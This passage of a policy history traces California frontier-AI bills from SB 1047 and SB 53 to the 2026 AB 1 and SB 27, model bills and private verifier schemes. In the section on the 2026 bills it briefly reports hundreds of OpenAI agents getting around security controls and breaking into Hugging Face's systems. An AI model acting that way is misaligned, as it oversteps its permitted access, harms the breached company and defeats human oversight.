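Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists several of the August changes, and KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reports the limit on lawsuits. The change in the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" matters because courts have centuries of experience with the new standard and far less with the old one. "Reasonable care" comes from the ordinary law of negligence, which requires everyone to take such care not to harm others. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* judged that the new wording probably meant less rigorous safety work and more legal certainty.

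Anthropic got much of what it had asked for. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. The documentary maker attributes this lukewarm support to opposing pressure from employees who wanted the bill and from Amazon, a major investor, which disliked the identity checks on cloud customers.

The sponsors did not decide which of these changes to accept, so SB 1047 would not have met Senator Jerry Hill's strict definition of a sponsored bill. Wiener negotiated with Anthropic and other companies himself, and he told KQED that he made the August changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor. Calvin's role was to explain the amendments. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, published on the campaign's website, presents them as Wiener's.

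The Assembly privacy committee also proposed changes of its own, which made the bill stricter. The final text kept the committee's audit requirement and brought its starting date forward to 2026. The committee also got Wiener to promise further work on enforcement, whistleblower protection and placing CalCompute within the state's universities.

The final bill still contained most of what the sponsors had worked on, including the computing threshold, the safety protocols, the shutdown requirement, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The sponsors had the most influence in the five months before the bill was introduced, when they helped settle the structure that others later debated.

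### The votes and the veto

The bill passed its three Assembly committees by 8–0, 9–1 and 11–3, according to the vote history on FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site. The full Assembly approved it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists the Senate vote as 29–9, while other records list it as 30–9. Nine senators voted against this milder version, though only one had voted in May against a version with a new regulator and criminal penalties. Calvin had noticed that opposition outside the Capitol also grew louder as Wiener made concessions.

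Some of California's members of Congress also opposed the bill. One of them, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives and a San Francisco Democrat like Wiener, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". The documentary maker compared letters opposing the bill and thought that arguments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reappeared in a letter by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, then in letters from members of Congress, and finally in Pelosi's statement.

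Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to regulating models by their size. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* quotes his two main reasons. He said that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large system would face strict rules even when it performed basic functions in low-risk settings.

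The August amendments had not tried to solve either problem. From Newsom's point of view, the June amendment had made the first one worse, because it narrowed the bill further towards expensive models to protect startups. Calvin had conceded a month earlier that some dangerous models would fall below the thresholds and that this was a fair objection. He answered that a state law could do little about a dangerous model that someone could train for $10,000, because such a model would spread regardless of California's liability rules. On the second problem, Wiener had argued that the state should regulate both models and their uses, and had noted that some critics who preferred to regulate uses were also fighting the bills that did so.

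The legislature did not override the veto by the 30 November deadline. The Senate had passed the bill with more than the two thirds needed to override, but the Assembly's 48 votes were six short. Newsom had promised to work with outside experts on another approach. While they worked, Wiener introduced SB 53, which contained only CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, the parts of SB 1047 he considered least controversial.

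## How did a university-led report help turn a vetoed bill into law?

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on the same subject. Scott Wiener introduced both bills. Between the veto and the signing, a panel appointed by Newsom and made up mostly of university researchers studied how California should govern the most capable AI models. SB 53's supporters presented the bill as a way to put the panel's work into law.

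When an official commissions a report, researchers publish their advice and other people decide which parts to put into a bill. Unlike outside sponsors, the researchers don't look for a legislator or campaign for a text. SB 53 also had outside sponsors, so two kinds of outside organisation influenced the law.

### The governor's panel

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom turned to three people to lead what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill, co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Jennifer Tour Chayes is dean of the College of Computing, Data Science, and Society at the University of California, Berkeley. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, is president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think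 tank.

Newsom asked for help with an approach to using and governing generative AI, including guardrails against serious risks. The panel read his request as mainly about frontier models and left out subjects such as jobs and the environmental effects of data centres. Of the 23 people who wrote or advised on the report, 19 were at Stanford or Berkeley. All of them contributed as individual scholars, not on behalf of their institutions.

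The panel published a draft on 18 March 2025. Its 24 named reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who had backed SB 1047. The panel released the final version on 17 June after public feedback on the draft, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) offers eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and says it does not argue for or against any particular bill.

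Most of the principles concern information. AI companies know far more about their models' risks than anyone else, so the report recommends that they disclose how they assess and reduce those risks. Under its recommendations, outside evaluators could check the companies' claims with legal protection, and employees could report dangers without punishment. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and users could report them too. The report also recommends that any threshold for deciding which companies a law covers be easy to change as the technology changes.

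Newsom's veto message had demanded rules based on "empirical evidence and science", which is difficult when the feared catastrophe has not happened. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues argued that the science of testing AI was too immature for lawmakers to rely on observed harms alone, and that they should also use modelling, simulations and the history of other industries. They cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about lung cancer. The report gave Newsom an academic argument for acting before a disaster.

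Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* judged that the report's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed. But the report did not seriously discuss legal liability, the part of SB 1047 that companies had fought hardest.

### A small bill that was already moving

When Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it had two parts, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The panel can't have been the source of either, because its draft report came out two months later. None of the panel's eight principles mentions a public computing cluster.

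The whistleblower clause protected employees who reported a "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model would help cause more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. It covered only developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, names the three outside sponsors that the bill still had at the end, and records no timely opposition. The bill passed its three Senate committees with no votes against it, and the full Senate approved it 37–0 on 28 May.

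On 8 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added most of the provisions the law is now known for. Large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and a report on each new model, and tell the attorney general about serious incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then took more from the report. Its analysis for a hearing on 16 July, *SB 53* (2025), lists yearly outside audits among the additions. The audits would start only in 2030, to give an industry of AI auditors time to grow.

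### From recommendation to clause

On 5 September, a week before the Assembly vote, a long set of amendments cut back many of these provisions "to address opposition concerns", in the words of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis of *SB 53* (2025). The table compares the report with the bill before and after those amendments.

| What the report recommended | SB 53 in July 2025, with the committee's additions | SB 53 as signed |
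|---|---|---|
| Developers disclose how they manage risks | Publish a detailed safety protocol | Publish and follow a simpler "frontier AI framework" |
| Developers disclose tests done before release | Publish the results for each new model | Publish summaries for each new model |
| Oversight of models that companies use internally | Publish risk assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state |
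| Independent checks on safety claims | Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits; developers disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| Compulsory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Reports to the attorney general within 15 days | Reports to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but most kinds of incident count only if they cause harm |
| Protection for whistleblowers, including on dangers that break no law | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on safety risks |
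| Thresholds that can change with the technology | Attorney general could redefine which developers the law covers | Department of Technology can only advise the Legislature |
| No simple thresholds based on a company's size | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |

The September amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A company needs $500 million in annual revenue to count as a "large frontier developer", so the fine for each violation would be at most 0.2 percent of its revenue for a year. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which would have been $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered.

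A few of the late changes made the bill stricter. The threshold for a "catastrophic" risk fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. The July version had exempted frontier developers below the revenue threshold, but they now had to publish a short report on each model and disclose serious incidents. The report proposed legal protection for outside evaluators, but the law did not include it.

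The last row of the table shows the clearest conflict between the report and the bill. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that small companies can build powerful and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done, so a revenue threshold might miss them. Bauer-Kahan's committee introduced such a threshold anyway, to spare startups. The report endorsed no bill, so opponents could cite it as well as supporters. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations then quoted the panel's warning to argue against the bill, along with its advice to be careful about publishing specific security flaws.

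### What the sponsors did

Wiener's office and three outside sponsors, not the panel, drafted the bill and campaigned for it. The sponsors were Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 for the Action Fund, was now Encode's general counsel.

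The committee analyses don't identify who drafted the July clauses, but they show how the sponsors used the report. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reprints a letter in which the Secure AI Project and its allies match four of the panel's recommendations to four parts of the bill, quoting the report each time. The groups acknowledge that the report endorsed no legislation but still call it "the foundation for SB 53". The letter also shows that some required elements of the safety protocols came from a second academic source, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the panel had cited.

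The sponsors used the governor's name as well as the scholars'. When Encode AI (2025) announced the July amendments, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action described them as protections "recommended by Gov. Newsom's AI commission". This was a more useful argument than any she'd had for SB 1047, because Newsom had picked these advisers himself, which made their ideas harder to dismiss as one-sided than an advocacy group's.

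After the signing, the governor's office and the bill's sponsors gave different accounts of where the law came from. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) credits the panel and does not mention the sponsors. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) leaves out the panel and describes the law as the end of a "multi-year campaign" by Wiener and the three sponsors. Olle's statement gave more space to CalCompute than to safety. Both accounts are partly right. The panel supplied the reasoning and the outline of the disclosure rules, while Wiener and the sponsors supplied a bill that was already halfway through the legislature when the report arrived.

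### Votes, companies and opponents

SB 53 met less opposition in the legislature than SB 1047, although that bill had also passed easily. The Senate had first approved SB 1047 by 32–1 and the Assembly by 48–16. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists the Assembly vote as 45–7, a count it recorded before the roll call was available. The 37–0 vote is not evidence of support for the panel's disclosure rules, since Wiener added them six weeks later.

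Anthropic's position changed more. In 2024 it had said only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it formally supported SB 53. In a letter to the legislature, it said the bill put "trust but verify" into practice by requiring disclosure, unlike the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It added that it and several competitors already did most of what the bill required, and that a legal duty would stop rivals from gaining an edge by dropping those practices.

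In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law granted a small part of this request by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule instead, provided that the rule is at least as strict.

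Nine business groups still opposed the bill in September, including four that opposed it unless it was amended. The list of supporters has more than 50 entries, but three of them are Encode under different names. Another is the University of California, which could end up hosting CalCompute. Transformer reported that companies had fought SB 1047 in public but now made their case mostly in Wiener's office. They now complained about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws rather than liability.

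### Did academic authorship make the difference?

Both bills passed the legislature, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. His stated objections to SB 1047 only partly explain why. He had criticised it for covering only the largest models and for ignoring how people used them. SB 53 has the same computing threshold, also ignores how people use a model, and reserves its main duties for the richest companies. He had also objected to the lack of an expert study, and this was the one objection that no longer applied when he signed SB 53.

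Further evidence of the report's influence is that Li, who had opposed SB 1047, joined the other two leaders in a statement that SB 53 "moves us towards" the report's principles. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed his own advisers' recommendations, and the companies would have found it hard to call the advisers' work extreme. Wiener also thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", so the governor's staff had a part in the final text.

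SB 53's weaker provisions are at least as good an explanation for why it became law. The law doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model, require a way to shut one down or create a new regulator. It adds no liability for a catastrophe, though companies can be fined if they fail to publish or report what it requires, make false statements or break their own safety frameworks. Transformer noted that a published framework could still help a jury decide what counts as reasonable care, but this is a far smaller threat than the lawsuits SB 1047 would have allowed. The first version of SB 53 was weaker still, and it had drawn no timely opposition before the panel finished its work.

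Anthropic's support probably helped but can't have been decisive. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 after Anthropic cautiously approved of it, and OpenAI was still asking for exemptions in 2025. Anthropic also gave its support partly because of the other changes, citing both the panel and the lighter duties in its letter.

The politics had also changed. President Biden's executive order on AI was no longer in force, and Congress had rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws shortly before the July amendments. Governor Newsom, who might run for president, had reason to show that California would act where Washington had not, and polls suggested that Democratic voters distrusted AI companies. But he also needed donors from the technology industry, and two new campaign groups had formed to fight AI regulation. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised SB 1047, put the chance that Newsom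 would sign SB 53 by the end of September at about 75 percent.

The bill's lighter duties probably mattered most to its passage. Where the report's advice would have burdened companies, as with audits, the legislature dropped it despite the professors' reputations. The report gave legislators a set of moderate proposals and gave Newsom a reason to change his mind. That influence may owe more to who commissioned the report than to who wrote it, and the same scholars might have had much less effect writing without an invitation. Only experiments that vary the name on a proposal can separate the two influences.

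### The 2026 bills

SB 53 took effect in 2026, and within months its late amendments seemed to have weakened its reporting rules. In one incident, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got around security controls and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold. The public knew about these incidents largely because companies chose to disclose them. The September 2025 amendments had limited most reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, which for a loss of control means death or injury.

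In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on the private bodies that check AI systems, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and one regulating AI auditors. Later that month, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited the commissioned 2025 report as the basis for SB 53. Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order also revived the "kill switch" from the bill Newsom had vetoed.

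The new report came out on 18 November. This time a state agency wrote it, with advice from four experts, three of them professors. One was Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who had reviewed the 2025 draft. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends compulsory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors without human input.

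Legislators introduced two bills along these lines on 7 December, the first day of the new session. Bauer-Kahan is the author of AB 1, the ASSURE Act. It would turn SB 53 from a disclosure law into one with standards and inspectors:

- Frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition would cover the recent losses of control.
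- They would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- The state would assign evaluators to work inside "large" developers. Spending of more than $100 million a year on frontier research would make a developer large, replacing the revenue test that the 2025 panel had warned against.
- The Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

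The evaluators' role goes well beyond the audits that Bauer-Kahan's committee added to SB 53, which were later removed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause reading of both bills, that AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations.

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would let the state slow AI development. Developers would report each month how they divided their computing power between research, serving customers and reducing risks, and outsiders would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power a company uses for frontier research, set a minimum for safety work, and delay the use of new models to automate AI research. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) says the bill targets the five fastest-moving companies, with caps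 that the office would adjust every quarter. Mowshowitz supports both bills but thinks SB 27 would have been well outside mainstream debate a year earlier.

Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsor both bills with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Bauer-Kahan's page lists only the two advocacy groups as sponsors. Mowshowitz, citing Calvin, writes that the attorney general formally co-sponsors only a handful of bills a year.

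Bonta can help a bill in ways that an advocacy group cannot. His department enforces SB 53, so its lawyers can advise on which violations they could prove in court and what enforcement would cost. For SB 53, the department had asked for eight extra staff and about $2 million a year. An elected official also attracts attention. White (2026) reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Bonta and Becker presented SB 27 at a joint press conference, and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) put Bonta ahead of the senator in its headline. Support from the state's chief law officer also makes it harder to portray a bill as the project of two small non-profits.

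Kroeger's figures are a reason for some caution about how much this will help. Bills sponsored only by public bodies had the largest advantage. AB 1 and SB 27 have both public and outside sponsors, and the advantage for such bills was about half as large. Most of the bills behind these figures were also far less contentious than a speed limit on AI research.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so he won't decide on either bill. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But Congress could override state laws on AI model development for three years if it passes the Great American AI Act, now a bipartisan discussion draft.

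## What becomes of a model bill published before it has a legislator?

Scott Wiener published an outline of what became SB 1047 and then looked for organisations to help him write the full text. Some organisations instead publish a complete model bill before any legislator has agreed to introduce it, and offer it to any office that wants it.

### Why publish finished text

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, wrote one of the most ambitious model bills on AI. CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, called the bill a "proof of concept" in a 2025 appeal for donations. He thought AI safety groups had no concrete policy to offer in the spring of 2023, when warnings from prominent researchers and executives alarmed Congress, and so wasted an opportunity.

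Congress was slow to write its own bill. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a one-page framework in September 2023 but had not followed it with a bill by the time Green-Lowe wrote. Four other senators, including Mitt Romney, took eight months to turn a two-page framework into a bill that dealt only with the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

Writing a bill also forces its drafters to settle questions that a report can leave open. Congressional staff kept asking CAIP which department would run its proposed regulator. CAIP learned that the National Institute of Standards and Technology did not want to enforce safety rules, and concluded that the Department of Commerce would need a new office.

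A finished text also saves a legislator's staff time. Green-Lowe estimates that the average congressional staffer may have only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, a figure repeated by a former colleague in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (2025). Three consumer and privacy groups went further to make their model state bill, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), easy to adopt. They took its wording from existing laws and bills where possible, used square brackets to mark where each state should add its own details, and tried to anticipate the constitutional challenges that industry groups have brought against similar laws.

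In Hall and Deardorff's terms, a published model bill is a subsidy that no legislator has yet accepted. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried to reduce the work an office would have to add. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) invited offices to take the whole bill, split off a part or negotiate a compromise, and said that CAIP did not need the credit.

### The Center for AI Policy's bill

CAIP published the first version, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, in April of that year. It would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee whom the Senate would confirm. The agency would sort AI systems into tiers:

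- **Low concern.** A system trained with fewer than 10^24 computing operations would start in this tier and face no restrictions.
- **Medium concern.** A developer using more computing power than that would register its training plan in advance and test the system every month. If the system scored 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks, the developer would have to report this and stop training.
- **High concern.** This tier covered systems with at least one capability likely to pose a major security risk, and systems at or near the frontier of AI development. Developers would need permits.
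- **Extremely high concern.** The agency would have 12 months to define this tier and 30 months to write its rules for deployment.

The starting point for the medium tier was a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold, though the duties at that level were much lighter.

A developer of a high-concern system would need separate permits for its hardware, for training, for possessing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and for deployment. A substantial change to the model would require a new application. Three officials, picked at random from a pool of "AI judges", would score each application within 60 days, using criteria such as the developer's plans for preventing theft and shutting the system down. A rejected applicant could appeal to a board and then to the courts. Developers of specialised systems, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a form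 of less than two pages.

The bill would also change the law on compensation. Developers would be strictly liable for harm, except in cases of genuine error, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. If several companies contributed to the same harm, each could have to pay for all of it. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that it had released the model openly or that nobody could have foreseen the model's behaviour.

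The heaviest criminal penalties were 10 to 25 years in prison, for offences such as training a system after the agency had refused a permit. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and then suspend permits, seize model weights or halt all frontier development. Only Congress could extend the emergency.

### What a close reading found

Zvi Mowshowitz went through the 2024 text clause by clause, as he later did with California's AB 1 and SB 27. He called it "forceful, flawed and thoughtful" and supported most of its main ideas, including permits for dangerous systems and emergency powers. Many of his objections were that it gave officials too much discretion. For example, the agency would score applicants partly on their reputation and resources, which could shut out newcomers or companies that had annoyed the government. A company could also spend a lot of money preparing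 to train a system without knowing what score it needed.

He thought some of the bill's incentives were the wrong way round. Training without applying for a permit was a misdemeanour, but training after being refused one was a felony. Companies could appeal against a refusal, as defendants can in a criminal trial, even though the bill was mainly meant to avoid approving a dangerous system by mistake. He also thought the bill sidestepped a conflict over open models. Officials had to weigh the benefits of openness, but by his count a model with freely available weights would fail five of the eight tests for deployment, because its developer could not monitor it, withdraw it or prevent changes to it.

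Other readers were much more hostile. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill "abjectly unconstitutional". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours faster technological development, described it as the most authoritarian technology bill he had seen in his career and posted its section on the agency's power to make rules.

One clause in that section shows the risk of publishing every detail, because it gave Chilson something more specific to attack than a two-page framework would have. If Congress strikes down an agency's rule, the agency cannot then issue one that is substantially the same. Under CAIP's bill, a new rule would count as different if it changed one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent. If Congress rejected a rule with a $1 million fine, the agency could bring it back with a fine of $1.2 million. Mowshowitz had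 skipped this section on his first reading and left it to a chatbot, but he agreed that CAIP should delete the clause.

Mowshowitz also showed the bill to someone with experience in political campaigns outside AI, who thought it was professionally drafted and "a very good v1". The reader mainly objected that an existing agency could do the work with less delay than a new one. Mowshowitz is not a lawyer and shares CAIP's fear of catastrophe, so his reading is better evidence of how the bill would work than of whether it would survive in court.

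### Revision and closure

A year later, CAIP published a second version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. Green-Lowe described it as friendlier to Republicans because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. Developers would have to satisfy an independent auditor that their safeguards were adequate before getting a deployment permit. A smaller federal office would review the audits and could demand more safeguards.

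According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the new version exempted anyone who spent less than $1 billion on training, ten times the cost threshold in SB 1047. Private groups could sue only over disasters that had caused them at least $1 billion in tangible damage. The emergency powers remained, with compensation for innocent parties.

It is very unlikely that any member of Congress introduced either version. Green-Lowe's appeal lists CAIP's achievements in detail, including 406 meetings with congressional offices, and the former colleague's account lists them again after CAIP had closed. Neither list mentions an introduction, which would have been the most impressive item on it. CAIP called the bill "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress in 2025. Green-Lowe did not expect it to pass in any particular year, but wanted legislators to have a familiar plan ready when a disaster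 or public pressure made them act.

CAIP had some influence on other people's bills. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their drafts, including changes that gave a safety office more power and protected the financial independence of its officials. Green-Lowe would not name the offices, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered, and none of the three bills passed. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills and was the only listed endorser of one on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Drafting experience probably helped CAIP's staff spot weaknesses in other offices' texts, though no office took up their own.

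The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) did not last long enough to test Green-Lowe's strategy. It ran out of money in 2025 and laid off most of its staff, keeping only a training network for young advocates and a confidential service reviewing legislation. It estimated that it would need about $150,000 a month to restart. The former employee blames both the donors and CAIP's own mistakes, saying that it hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs, and lost two founding members early over disagreements about direction. The former employee also argues that donors hold advocacy groups to a higher standard than research bodies because a failed campaign can entrench a bad policy or make an issue partisan.

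### Private verifiers, from theory to statute

CAIP's second bill relied on private auditors, and other organisations had been developing a similar idea. Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar who later advised California on its 2026 report, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. In such a market, the government sets the required results, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and lose their licences if they fail to achieve the results. Hadfield and Clark hoped that private bodies would keep up with the technology better than a government agency could.

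Fathom, a non-profit funded by philanthropy, turned a version of this idea into a bill. Freedman's *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations* traces the proposal to Fathom's research on how the United States had governed earlier new technologies. Unlike CAIP, Fathom found a legislator to carry its idea. Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 813 in 2025. His office's *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence* presented it as a "third-way" model in which independent experts would write the standards.

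Under the first version of the bill, California's attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its developer could escape liability unless the misconduct was intentional. Hadfield and Clark's proposal made hiring a private regulator compulsory, but the bill made it voluntary and offered the legal protection as an incentive.

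Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio soon signed an open letter supporting the bill, published in Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025). But groups that usually oppose each other objected to it. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of vague terms and the exclusion of industry, while trial lawyers and consumer groups objected to the protection from lawsuits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gave the example of a company that notices a safety problem in its certified self-driving cars but keeps them on the road, where one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the victim's family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable.

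The committee also raised Fathom's interest in the bill. The attorney general would have to designate at least one certifier, and Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, therefore hoped to do the work the bill would create. As a non-profit, it had no shareholders to enrich, but it would still have gained income and authority.

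McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a "rebuttable presumption". A court would assume that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, but a victim could present evidence that it had not. He also agreed to rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing a certifier's donors. The committee then approved the bill 10–0, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), but the bill stalled over the summer.

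By January 2026 the bill called the certifiers "independent verification organisations" and would have a state commission oversee them. The California Legislature's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* still lists Fathom as the bill's source. By July the bill had also lost the presumption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a seven-member commission that would write minimum standards and stricter ones. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI. The final text replaced the commission with a state agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

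The Assembly passed this version 67–6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and no senator voted against it. Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reported that Fathom and McNerney's office called it the first state framework of its kind. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 2028 to decide how verifiers qualify and makes hiring one voluntary for companies.

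In June 2026, before California had finished considering the idea, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included it in a discussion draft they released, the Great American AI Act. Section 112 uses California's new name for the verifiers but would require large frontier developers to use them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would license the verifiers.

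| | Regulatory markets | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813 as signed, September 2026 | Section 112 draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private body? | Government | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Must companies hire one? | Yes | No | No | Yes, for large frontier developers, twice a year |
| Who decides what it checks? | The private body, within results set by government | The private body, under a plan the attorney general cannot change | The private body proposes methods; the agency decides whether it qualifies | Federal rules set minimum requirements |
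| What does passing do for a company? | Satisfies a legal duty | Blocks most injury claims | Gives a court evidence to consider, with no guaranteed effect | Helps satisfy a legal duty |

The only idea common to every version is that government approves private experts, who assess the AI. By the time SB 813 passed, it had lost most of the legal protection meant to attract companies. The federal draft restored the compulsion in Hadfield and Clark's proposal but gave government more control over how verifiers work. California used the name "independent verification organizations" at least four months before the federal draft appeared, which suggests that the congressional drafters knew of SB 813, though it doesn't show that they worked from its text.

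The idea of using verifiers also outlasted the draft. Trahan's separate July bill, the FRONTIER Act, included a section requiring them for "very large" developers (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026).

### Would companies capture their verifiers?

A company that chooses and pays its own inspector can look for a lenient one. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned in 2025 that, under SB 813, certifiers competing for business would lower their standards. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects the same from an Illinois law that requires yearly audits, because auditors would compete to cause their customers the least trouble. This problem threatens the theory of regulatory markets, which relies on competition to improve the inspectors' work.

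Supporters reply that the government can control what the verifiers compete on. Under section 112, the federal centre would write rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure of funding and the minimum content of an audit, and could take away a verifier's licence. Bullock argues that a federal agency could make such a system work, but that Illinois lacks the legal powers and staff. Rep. Trahan's office adds that private bodies are "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator. Green-Lowe had also argued for compulsory audits on the grounds that, when audits are voluntary, a company can give an evaluator limited access or an early version of the model, and an evaluator who objects may lose the work.

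Licensing is a convincing answer to the worst abuses, such as a verifier that approves everything, but less so to small concessions that a regulator would struggle to detect. California's law bans payments that depend on the result of an assessment, but a company unhappy with the result can still hire a different evaluator next time. AB 1 would remove that choice by having the state assign evaluators. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer's money.

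Section 112 has another weakness, even if the verifier is honest. The federal centre could penalise a company for failing to hire a verifier or refusing it access to records, but Bullock points out that the draft does not clearly say what happens if the verifier finds the company's safeguards inadequate. Trahan's office has indicated that it may be willing to change this. Under CAIP's 2025 bill, the government could refuse such a company a permit.

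### The right to compute

Groups that want less regulation of AI publish model bills too. Montana enacted the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, wrote it, and the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in the state, supported it. The law protects people's right to own and use computing equipment for lawful purposes. To restrict that right, the state must show that the restriction is necessary and narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest. This is close to the strictest test American courts apply to laws that limit constitutional rights. The law also requires safeguards when AI controls critical infrastructure.

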